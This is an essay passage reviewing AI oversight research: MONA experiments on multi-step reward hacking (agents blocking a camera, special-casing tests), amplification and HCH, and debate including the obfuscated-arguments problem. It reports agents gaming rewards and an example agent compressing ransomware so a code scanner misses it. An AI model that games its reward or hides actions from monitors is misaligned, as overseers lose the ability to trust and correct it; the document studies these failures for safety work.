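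Some agents found the single-step hack of writing a special case for each test, but the penalty for long code kept this from increasing their reward. Lindner told Filan that agents did this more often under ordinary training than under MONA, and that he didn't know why.

### The blocked camera

Two steps are too few to show what happens between a horizon of one step and a very long horizon, so Farquhar and colleagues also used Camera Dropbox, a puzzle on a four-by-four grid. An agent can push two boxes around, and the designers want it to push one of them into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera looks along the bottom row, and the run ends when it sees a box go into the hole.

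The reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 for every step. The agent can exploit this setup by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the first. If the honest route takes 5 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for the honest route and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 for the hack.

To produce approval, the researchers computed a policy that does the job as intended and scored each action by how well that policy would do afterwards. Because the policy never goes for a second box, blocking the camera doesn't improve its results, so that action gets no extra approval.

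With this ideal approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. The researchers then lengthened the horizon, up to the full 50 steps, so that the agent also counted real rewards from later steps. Once the horizon passed a certain length, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack needed few steps and eventually from nearly all starting positions.

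They also added random errors to the approval. A one-step agent with a noisy overseer often failed at the task because it had nothing else to guide it. A somewhat longer horizon fixed this by letting the agent see enough real reward to correct for the overseer's mistakes. If the horizon was too long, the hack came back. A range of horizons in between gave good work without hacking, and Lindner gave Filan 5 to 15 steps as a rough example.

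More noise raised the lower end of the range, since a worse overseer needs more correction, but it hardly changed the number of steps at which the hack became worthwhile. Making the hack harder raised the upper end, so longer horizons stayed safe when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one. A designer can't rely on longer horizons being safe in a real project, because she doesn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

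Random errors are also an easier test than consistent ones. They are as likely to lower the score of a hack's first step as to raise it, whereas an overseer with a consistent blind spot might favour that step every time. Lindner agreed that consistent errors are more worrying but doubted that many would reward preparations for a hack. Agents with very noisy approval hacked more than agents with no approval, although those without approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

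A short-sighted agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries it. To test this, the researchers took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA and ideal approval. It stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behaviour earns the most reward, as well as which behaviour an agent happens to explore.

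All of these tasks are artificial, and Farquhar and colleagues designed them so that hacks would appear and be easy to spot. In one further task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack to prevent.

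### An approver that has to learn

Ideal approval in Camera Dropbox came from a computer that already had a correct method for doing the task. In March 2026, Heath replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from examples.

| | Hacked | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

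The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released, so they confirm what the original runs recorded but aren't an independent repetition. For the third row, Heath trained two simple classifiers on moves sampled from the puzzle. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

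The zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might make it competent or bring the hack back. The second classifier also needed someone to say which behaviour was a hack, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody recognises.

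### Six ways to produce approval

Approval can draw on results to varying degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, in roughly decreasing order of safety, and the reworded survey shows how they differ.

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the job herself and approves an action if it would help her. She had no plan to exploit a reworded survey, so the rewording gets no approval. This is among the safest choices, but it limits the agent to plans that she could carry out.
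2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. People can often judge a plan that they couldn't have made, so this leaves the agent more freedom. The researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
3. She hands the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. Traders who bet on next year's survey may see that the new wording will raise the scores. They have no reason to mention that this isn't what she wanted.
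4. She finishes the job herself, in a realistic simulation or in the world, and bases approval on the reward she gets. This stops hacks that she would be very unlikely to complete. But she might send out the reworded survey without noticing anything wrong, and so complete the hack for the agent.
5. The AI system finishes the job in a simulation. If the simulation is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary training. If it is imperfect, the agent at least has no reason to exploit features of the world that the simulation lacks.
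6. The AI system finishes the job in the real world, and the overseer turns the rewards it collects into approval.

The sixth construction is equivalent to ordinary training because approval equals the v of the ordinary objective. In the survey example, honest work earned 1 point per step, while rewording earned 0 at the first step and 3 at each later step. Over three steps, an overseer who replays the outcome gives honest work an approval of 1 + 1 = 2 and rewording an approval of 3 + 3 = 6. Adding the first step's reward gives totals of 1 + 2 = 3 for honest work and 0 + 6 = 6 for rewording, so an agent with a horizon of one step rewords the survey.

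Hacking can return well before that point. In a loan-decision experiment, MONA prevented a multi-step hack that ordinary training produced, but hacking reappeared when approval depended on how a frozen model completed the task.

Perfect foresight doesn't solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent with ideal approval acts optimally, just as a short-sighted learner does when its scores come from Q*, but "optimally" here means according to the reward as written. In Camera Dropbox, the policy that earns the most reward blocks the camera, so an overseer who predicted that reward perfectly would approve of blocking it. The experiment avoided this by taking approval from a policy that pursued what the designers really wanted.

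Filan found that the cases where MONA fails share a pattern in which the overseer foresees a good result but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee a hack's payoff gives it no special approval, and one who fully understands the hack disapproves of it. Filan's example was an agent that launches a second optimizing system, such as a program or a company. The overseer can check what the second system is supposed to achieve, and correctly expect it to succeed, without being able to predict its methods.

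Lindner accepted the danger for prediction markets but found it hard to imagine a person who predicts the result so well without foreseeing how it will come about. This seems less unusual in a large project than he suggests. A transit department that hires a construction firm can be fairly sure of getting its tunnel but may have little idea where the firm will cut corners. Much of the work towards an open-ended objective consists of delegating jobs like this.

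### How long a step should be

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step, so designers must choose how long a step is. Farquhar and colleagues want it to be safely shorter than the time the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. That time might be long for a weak agent and very short for a strongly superhuman one, though nobody knows how short.

Very short steps are wasteful. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah suggested that an agent that clicks buttons on a screen should take perhaps a hundred actions before the overseer scores it. Lindner told Filan that steps should be as long as possible without letting the agent cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. An agent doing research might work for an hour before the overseer judges whether its approach is good, whereas ordinary training would let it work for a day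 and score the finished result.

To find that length, Lindner would analyze how an agent could do harm and test how well the overseer judges work of different lengths. He also expected AI assistance to let overseers judge longer steps. A longer step isn't necessarily a problem, but more of the agent's planning happens within it, where only the overseer's judgment can catch a hack.

Designers can also keep the step fixed and lengthen the horizon, as in Camera Dropbox. The agent then counts real rewards in full for the next M steps, and approval covers everything after that. A discount would instead shrink later rewards gradually. The cut-off is imperfect because the horizon moves forward with each step, and what the agent will do at the next step affects the value of what it does now. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than planning for the whole run, but they say its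 effects are hard to predict.

### Move 37 and the cost in ability

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. If the overseer mistakes a brilliant move for a blunder and scores it low, the agent never learns that the move would have won the game.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that this move is the best example. Lee thought about it for a long time instead of dismissing it, and commentators seemed to see some sense in it once it was played, so a top player might have scored it quite well. Filan thought some opening moves that Go programs discovered later were better examples. People thought those moves were bad until they had followed the game about ten moves further, out of around 200. If he is right, a horizon of ten steps or a more patient overseer could recover much of what MONA would lose in Go. That is less helpful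 for a metro, where the benefits of an unusual decision might take decades to appear.

MONA can still produce an agent better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over after the agent's action, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. For example, a planner who would have proposed a bus lane worth 6 may recognise that the agent's tram proposal is worth 8. An agent trained to imitate her would have proposed the bus lane.

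The guarantee covers only one round of improvement over a fixed expert. Ordinary training repeats the process, using the improved agent's own results to judge the next round, which is how a Go program gets far beyond human play. Lindner was nevertheless optimistic, because he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he couldn't have thought of it himself. Filan suggested measuring the lost ability directly by training a Go program on approval from a good amateur's judgment of each position, to see how far beyond the amateur it gets. Go would be a clean test because its reward has no flaw to exploit.

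In the coding experiment, MONA lowered the measured reward and improved the real result. But the researchers had designed the task around a damaging reward hack. When the reward is accurate, short-sighted training can only worsen results, except where it helps the agent explore. Lindner also expected the overseer's time to cost more than the method saves in computation.

### Whether to use it now

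Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of 2025 with MONA. They thought developers could still find most hacks and correct the reward, and should improve their monitoring first. But they warned against training on the monitor's output. In their example, an agent whose goal is to make money discovers that it can send out ransomware, and a program that scans outgoing code detects the ransomware. If developers penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent gains nothing from compressing the code unless the overseer sees some use for compression.

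The advice is now dated. One reason Shah gave for it, in the discussion below the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, was that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind. Gray Swan's tests in 2026 show that serious reward hacking is now more of a problem, at least for some developers' models. The tests provide less evidence about multi-step hacking, and since graders recognised every hack they counted, better monitoring might still be the easier remedy.

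In the same discussion, a reader asked why AI companies weren't already using MONA to build computer-using agents if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about companies' reasons, but pointed out that MONA often lowers the measured reward, and that this outweighs its benefit while there is little reward hacking to prevent. He added that the core team had moved on to other work.

Something close to MONA was already common in chatbot training. Lindner told Filan that developers who train on human feedback usually optimize a single response, so there is no later reward to pass back to it. The real change would be applying MONA to agents that take many steps, and his team had hoped to demonstrate this on a realistic task. When they started, language-model agents rarely tried anything sensible enough for training to reinforce, under MONA or any other method. By mid-2025, he thought this test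 had become much easier to run.

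## Amplification: answering hard questions by delegating parts

Shah's defence of short-sighted training depends on the overseer staying more capable than the system, and Christiano proposed amplification to keep her ahead. She gives parts of a question to copies of the system and combines their answers, and the system learns from the combined answer. Christiano preferred to use amplification with approval, training the system to seek the approval of the overseer and her AI helpers working as a team.

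### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues describe the loop for a model that answers questions. Suppose the question is which of two transit designs a city should build.

1. A person reads the question and asks a subquestion that would help, such as what each design would cost.
2. A copy of the model answers it.
3. She reads the answer and asks another subquestion, and she repeats this a fixed number of times.
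4. She combines what she has learned into an answer to the original question.
5. The model trains on the original question and her final answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly.

At first the model answers at random, so the person using it can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. The model learns to imitate those answers. She can then give it easy subquestions and use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. At every stage, the person working with copies of the model should do a little better than one copy alone, so the model always has something to learn.

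No one could work fast enough to produce every training example this way. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model to imitate the person, and it does most of the splitting and combining. The person still handles some questions because the main model's answers to the subquestions change as it improves, and the second model needs current examples to imitate.

Programs that play Go improve by a similar cycle. A slow search finds better moves than the program's quick judgment, and training then brings the quick judgment closer to the search. The rules of Go determine who won, but in amplification only the person's way of splitting questions and combining answers specifies the goal.

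### Thirteen steps through a permutation

One of the tasks on which Christiano and colleagues tested the loop is simple enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each number in a list to a number in the same list, with no two going to the same place. The task is to start at a number x, apply the rule k times and report where one ends up, which mathematicians write as σᵏ(x). The splitter roughly halves k each time:

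σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 1, and the question is σ¹³(1). Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, the splitter first asks a copy of the model for σ⁶(1), which is 3. It then asks for σ⁶(3), which is 5. Finally it looks up σ(5) and gives the answer, 2. The second subquestion depends on the answer to the first, so the splitter couldn't have written both in advance.

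If the model can't answer questions about sixth powers yet, the splitter can halve those questions too. It splits σ⁶(1) into σ³(1), which is 2, and then σ³(2), which is 3. Each third power takes three lookups.

Splitting σ¹³(1) completely uses seven workers and 13 lookups, the same number of lookups as applying the rule 13 times. The advantage is that no worker takes more than three steps. Once the model has learned sixth powers, a thirteenth power takes only two questions and one lookup. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that none of their splits would be efficient if someone carried them out in full. The loop avoids this inefficiency by splitting each question only once and relying on what the model has already learned to answer the parts.

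### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried five such tasks. A hand-written program took the person's place as the splitter.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Splitting queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where does x end up after k steps? | Halve k | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Find the values of the variables it depends on | 6,000 |
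| Labelled trees | Which label belongs to the tree containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first point on the way and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Patterns with blanks | What do the values of all strings that fit the pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

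For comparison, they trained models on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the same tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The small numbers in the table count only the splitter's work. The main model still trained on a huge number of answers, but copies of the model had helped to produce them. The method saves expert effort, which matters if the expert is a person.

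In the shortest-path task, the loop can start from almost nothing. To find the first point on the way from x to y, the program gets a suggestion from the model, compares it with another suggestion or a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer to y. The model also estimates the distances, so early choices are poor, but they only have to be slightly better than before.

All five tasks have exact answers and known ways to split them. The experiments show that the loop can be stable when the splits are good, which wasn't obvious for a model that learns mostly from its own answers. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or on whether a model could learn the messy splits that people would produce.

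### Splitting the transit question

For a realistic case, Christiano and colleagues sketch how someone might compare the two transit designs. In shortened form:

- Compare how useful the designs are.
  - Which routes and groups of users would each serve well or badly?
  - How many people would use each one, and could it carry them?
  - How fast would journeys be, and how often would services be late or unavailable?
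- Compare what the designs cost.
  - What did similar projects cost to build, and how does this one differ?
  - What would maintenance cost over time?
  - What would construction and the finished system do to the landscape and to people's lives?
  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- Search each design for risks and other problems.

Many of these, such as finding the cost of similar projects, are nearly bounded tasks. Searching for risks is still open-ended, because nobody can say beforehand what would count as finding them all.

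The person makes value judgments when choosing what to ask. If the council wants the line so that a poor district can reach the hospital, somebody has to ask about that district. The list includes a question about groups of users, so a careful worker might bring it up. But nothing in the method shows when a subquestion is missing. A transit comparison that leaves out the hospital still looks complete, whereas leaving out a step in the permutation task gives a wrong answer that anyone can check.

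They enter again when she combines the answers. Suppose one design costs 1 billion less to build and the other would save the city 3 billion in thirty years. If the city discounts the future by 2% a year, the later saving is worth about 1.66 billion today and the second design wins. At 5% it is worth about 0.69 billion and the first design wins. Workers can look up the interest rate the city pays on its debt, but not how much it should care about its residents thirty years from now.

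Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn these judgments along with everything else, and eventually to help combine the answers. The model would then answer subquestions such as how to weigh the present against the future, and the person's values would influence the result mainly through the examples she had supplied earlier.

### Whether small gains add up

Because the loop repeats, splitting doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the loop can still train on that improvement. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. As support, they cite human organizations, which often outperform individuals, although people disagree about how far that comparison goes.

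Whether small gains add up to a large one depends on how quickly they shrink in later rounds. If every round improved the model by 10%, it would be more than twice as good after eight rounds. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the one before, the total improvement would never pass 22%. The model also loses something each time it learns to imitate the combined answers, and progress stops when that loss is as large as the gain from splitting. So a person has to keep finding useful ways to coordinate the copies even after each copy is better than she is at most of the work. The 2018 tasks couldn't test this, because the program's rules for splitting worked as well for the hardest questions as for the easiest.

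### Questions the model never practised

The training questions must also cover every subquestion that comes up. In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues chose the powers so that a model learning σ¹³ would also practise σ⁶ and σ³. They leave it to the designer to do the same for real tasks. That is much harder for an objective whose subquestions appear only during the work, as when a crew digging a metro tunnel hits groundwater.

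Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested a related assumption on small models that worked out nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit. One kind of model solved each subproblem in a fresh context that contained nothing else, and passed back only the answer. The other kind read the whole record of the work so far. Both were nearly perfect on problems no longer than those in training. On problems 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the models with separate contexts got 99.3% right and the others 24.5%. Beyond five times the limit, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%, the latter about the same as guessing a digit.

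This is good evidence for splitting, since a long problem can consist entirely of familiar pieces. But the guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove applies only to familiar subproblems inside an unfamiliar larger one. The models with separate contexts did worse on the longest problems partly because some of the pieces were longer than any in training.

### Many copies, shared mistakes

A team of copies avoids some of the problems that human teams have. Christiano and colleagues point out that each copy is trained only to solve the problem it is given, so a coordinator doesn't have to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. This advantage depends on what the copies learned, because a model with an unwanted long-term aim can earn the same reward in training. If every copy had the same unwanted aim, the team would be more dangerous.

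Copies also share blind spots. If the model tends to underestimate construction costs, a copy that checks another's estimate will probably do so too.

Errors can also grow. Suppose that answering a question at one level takes two correct answers from the level below, and that the model adds a 1% error each time it learns a level. Its accuracy is 99% at the first level and 0.99³, or about 97%, at the second. By the fifth level, which it needs for permutation powers from 32 to 63, accuracy falls to 0.99³¹, or about 73%. Christiano and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy at each further level, but the models still learned the tasks. One likely reason is that random mistakes partly cancel out when a model trains on many examples, though consistent mistakes would not. Their program also returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent, which kept some wrong answers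 from spreading.

Larger language models show both outcomes. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave models long documents and let them write programs that could search the text, split it up and call helper models on the pieces. On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58 with one level of helpers and 76 with three. On a related test, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 36 alone and 48 with one level of helpers, but only 32 with three. Zhang and colleagues explain that Qwen3-Coder often wrote faulty code, and that helpers with helpers of their own passed the faults along.

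*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that deeper recursion made them ask redundant subquestions and give badly formatted answers, at a much higher cost. The useful depth of a tree therefore depends a lot on how reliable each worker is. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones may handle more levels before errors outweigh the benefits.

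### Losing the split

After training, the model answers without splitting the question into parts. Christiano and colleagues call the split an artifact of training and expect the model to work differently, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. They see this as an advantage because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much slower than considering them together. In the permutation example, a model might use the fact that 1, 3, 5, 2 and 7 form a loop of five. Every five steps lead back to the start, so 13 steps give the same result as three.

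That shortcut is always right, but a model can just as easily learn one that only happened to work in training. In the arithmetic experiment, the result of an inner step could equal the final answer on the training problems, so a model that read the whole record could learn to copy that result instead of doing the sum. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a shortcut is simpler than the shortest correct rule for the subproblem, a learner that uses it will get some familiar subproblem wrong when it appears on its own. Their models wrote out every step, which a model trained by amplification need not do, but both kinds of model can learn the wrong rule from correct examples.

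The original intent of an open-ended objective could get lost this way. Suppose the person, after considering everything, recommended the cheaper transit design in 95% of the training cases. A model that chose designs on cost alone would agree with her in those cases. The other 5% might be the cases in which she noticed that a poor district would lose its only bus, and there is no list of correct answers that would expose the model's mistake.

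In the discussion of an early talk on factored cognition, a reader asked why anyone should split questions at all if training then discards the tree. There is little reason to split questions that one person can answer, but for harder ones the tree produces the training answers. Designers can also use it to check the model, by having the person and the copies work through a sample of new questions and comparing the results with the model's direct answers. This takes time, and it would catch the cost-only model only if the sample included some of the unusual cases.

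### An endless tree of consultants

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) describes an ideal version of this delegation. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. He can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. The name HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called it his best way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

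The tree produces an answer only if the questions get simpler. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever does any work. If each Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into easier questions, the answers can pass back up the tree. When the questions form a loop, the definition no longer determines a single result. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes each Hugh into repeating it, which would be consistent with the definition. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out bad solutions like this.

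In the basic version, a copy answers one question and then disappears. A later version, often called strong HCH, lets a person ask the same copy further questions and send it pointers to what other copies have found.

The strong factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that, with enough people in the tree, HCH answers every question well. Plenty of practical work would need only the weaker claim that many useful questions can be split this way. (Debate needs a different hypothesis, because its judge only has to check an answer that someone else has found.) How well delegation works depends largely on how little each person can know about the rest of the work and still contribute. Ought hoped to compose difficult work from contributions that are "small and mostly context-free", made by people who don't know the big picture.

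Christiano didn't claim to know whether the strong hypothesis holds. When a commenter asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, he guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity, especially if they could use pointers. He added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and do roughly three million years of work. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, the same difficulty that supersymmetry poses in Ought's thought experiment.

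He also saw a conflict between ability and safety. The more cautious Hugh is about which answers he accepts, the less the tree can do, but the more likely it is to reflect what he wants.

### Handing in a report and leaving

A reader of Rafael Harth's series of posts on factored cognition explained why he was cautiously pessimistic about it by comparing understanding to a team meeting. You sit quietly until a colleague suggests an idea that you tried last week without success, and then you speak up. The reader thought a person's knowledge works in much the same way, with countless small pieces that become relevant only in certain situations. In factored cognition, he said, you present your report and leave, so you aren't there to object when someone suggests the bad idea.

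His example was the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac. The rule is imperfect, but people can still use it because they also know about the exceptions. When a program handles file names or draws windows, an experienced programmer remembers that the two systems differ. A worker asked only to report whether the rule holds would have to list every exception in advance or leave some out.

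Harth answered that this is a problem but may be solvable, and the reader agreed that the idea was still worth trying. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone suggested that a worker could spend an hour on a problem, write down everything they had figured out and pass it to the next worker. Harth counted this as a way of splitting a problem, though probably an inefficient one. It would preserve more of what each worker learned, but the notes would grow with every handover and the next worker would have to spend part of the hour reading them.

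Another reply is that, in strong HCH, a coordinator could call the programmer back. That works when she suspects the programmer knows something relevant, but in the meeting the colleague speaks up without being asked. She would catch more of these cases if she had every earlier worker review every later decision, but each worker would soon be following the whole project.

By the end of his series, Harth had become more doubtful himself. He observed that people working on a hard problem constantly switch between choosing a question and answering it, and that the answers help them choose better questions. As a rough model, suppose each answer increases a person's understanding by 10%. After 20 questions she understands about 6.7 times as much as at the start (1.1²⁰), but after 200, about 190 million times as much. Nothing grows like that for long, but the model shows why a limit on how often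 each person can switch might matter more than the total number of people.

Someone with only an hour could ask a copy which question to ask next. Harth doubted that this helps much, because finding the right questions may be about as hard as solving the problem. He concluded that HCH would probably not be superintelligent. He also put the chance at 85% that, in an experiment, people who didn't know a subject and had half an hour each would fail to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook on it. In a later discussion, another participant agreed that a small group was unlikely to manage it, but thought the approach might still work because proposals for it had long included much larger trees, automatic splitting and reuse of earlier answers.

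The objection applies most strongly to work where people don't know beforehand what will matter. A worker who computes σ⁶(3) has nothing to add later, but an engineer who surveyed the ground for a metro might have a lot to add when another team decides to move a station two years later.

### What became of the approach

By 2026, language models routinely split problems and call copies of themselves, but mostly to get more work done. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on long problems whose parts depend on each other. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could write programs that called copies, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to split the problems. But in mathematics, its score fell from 26% to 5.6% when it had to choose its own splits, and rose to 32% with the hints. So the ability to delegate can hurt performance when nobody supplies a good split, at least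 for a model of that generation.

Other researchers kept the step in which the model learns to answer without the split. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained splitter that writes subquestions for problems a model can't yet solve. The model learns from these hints and then has to answer without them. This resembles the 2018 loop, except that the training problems come with correct answers, so the method is useful for mathematics but doesn't help with a goal that nobody can score directly.

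*Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), from the AI company Deep Cogito, also kept the name. It announced models of 3 to 70 billion parameters trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", a common name for Christiano's loop. Here amplification means letting the model use more computation on an answer, for example by reasoning at length, checking its work or trying several times. The model then trains on the results so that it can do as well with less computation. Deep Cogito says an advantage of this approach is that the quality of an overseer doesn't limit the system.

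In Christiano's version, the person who splits the questions and combines the answers supplies the goal. Without her, the loop runs faster, but the only standard left is whatever the model applies to its own answers. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* acknowledges that developers still need techniques to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans.

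## Splitting the check instead of the work

Amplification only works if people can split a question well enough for workers to answer it from the pieces. An overseer could instead require only that people can split the work of checking an answer. She could let one system design a whole metro line using any reasoning, as long as people can check the finished design piece by piece. People already check mathematical proofs step by step, regardless of how they were found.

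Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is the best-known plan for this kind of check. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, and both train by playing against copies of themselves. After training, people can use the answers without holding the debates.

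Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument until one side has no reply, without seeing everything that matters about the two places. She relies on the systems to have picked the line that decides the question.

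### Down to one leaf

In the version that matters most for large problems, a proposer gives an answer and the claims that support it. A critic challenges one claim, and the proposer supports it with smaller ones. This continues until they reach a leaf, a claim small enough for the judge to check herself, and the critic wins if that claim is false.

Irving and colleagues describe how this would work for counting primes. Suppose the proposer says there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

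1. The proposer says that 1–8 contains 4 primes and 9–16 contains 3. The critic opens 9–16.
2. The proposer says that 9–12 contains 1 and 13–16 contains 2. The critic opens 13–16.
3. The proposer says that 13–14 contains 1 and 15–16 contains 1. The critic opens 15–16.
4. The proposer says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. The critic opens 15, and the judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5.

The two halves must add up to the number the proposer has just given, so if that number is false, at least one half is also false and the critic can challenge it. If the proposer had said 6, it could have answered truthfully at every step, and the critic would have had no error to find. The judge adds a few small numbers and checks whether one number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a million takes 20 rounds.

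Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect players and a judge limited to quick computations, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks answers directly can settle only questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is smaller. They treat the result as an analogy, because real judges are people and real systems don't play perfectly.

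Debate relies on its own hypothesis about splitting, that the correct answer to every question has a tree of supporting claims in which the judge can verify every leaf. Amplification also needs the people in the tree to find the right subquestions, even though each knows only a small part of the problem. In debate, a system that has worked on the whole problem can supply the tree. Harth was moderately optimistic about debate despite his doubts about HCH.

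Even if the right answer has a good tree, the critic still has to find the flaw in a bad one. In the prime example, it needs to know the correct count for each half to tell which half to open.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose a proposer argues in 100 steps that a metro tunnel under a river will be safe, and one step is wrong, which is enough to make the argument fail. The critic has learned from many other tunnels that the conclusion is false, but it can't tell which step is wrong. If it picks one at random for the judge to check, there is a 99% chance that she finds no error. She would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance of finding it. A few checks hardly help her tell this argument from a sound one, because she would probably find no error in either case.

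Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). It had come up when people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Barnes and Christiano had blocked other tricks. For example, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater who hadn't seen the rest of the debate. But they found no fix for obfuscated arguments, and thought someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

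These arguments are easy to make, and the proposer can hide the error without knowing where it is. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks an unrelated claim A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one is wrong, and neither side knows which. The proposer can split both claims again in the same way, and after seven rounds there are 128 claims with one error among them.

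Someone suggested in the discussion that both sides write out their full arguments first, so that the honest side can look for contradictions. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works, but only when an argument in terms the judge understands is short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) used roughly this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, and proved that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computation even against a dishonest one with vastly more. However, the proposer has to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which gives up much of the saving from opening only one branch.

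Barnes and Christiano had a broader worry about expert knowledge, and concluded that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify. For example, an engineer who has seen many tunnels may be right to be 90% sure that a design is bad, but may be unable to write an argument for it in which a layperson can verify every step. Amplification has the same weakness, because it can split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree may look just like a good one until someone expands all of it.

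### Asking for probabilities

The critic in the tunnel debate can't find the error, but it can correctly judge that the conclusion is false and that each step is probably right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate design in which the critic needs only those judgments.

A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it is right about the direction, and loses the same amount if it is wrong. At the end, a person judges the last subclaim, and her verdict replaces the estimate.

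In the tunnel debate, the estimator can say that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every step then has a 99% chance of being right, while the conclusion is certainly false. Suppose the prover picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

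The prover can profit only if it knows more than the estimator about where the error is. (The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims it considers at once, so a real debate would reach the 100 steps over several rounds.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest prover in this game can't do well on average against a suitable estimator, which needs only moderately more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can earn a positive reward against any estimator, provided it can answer its own subclaims correctly and its argument is stable.

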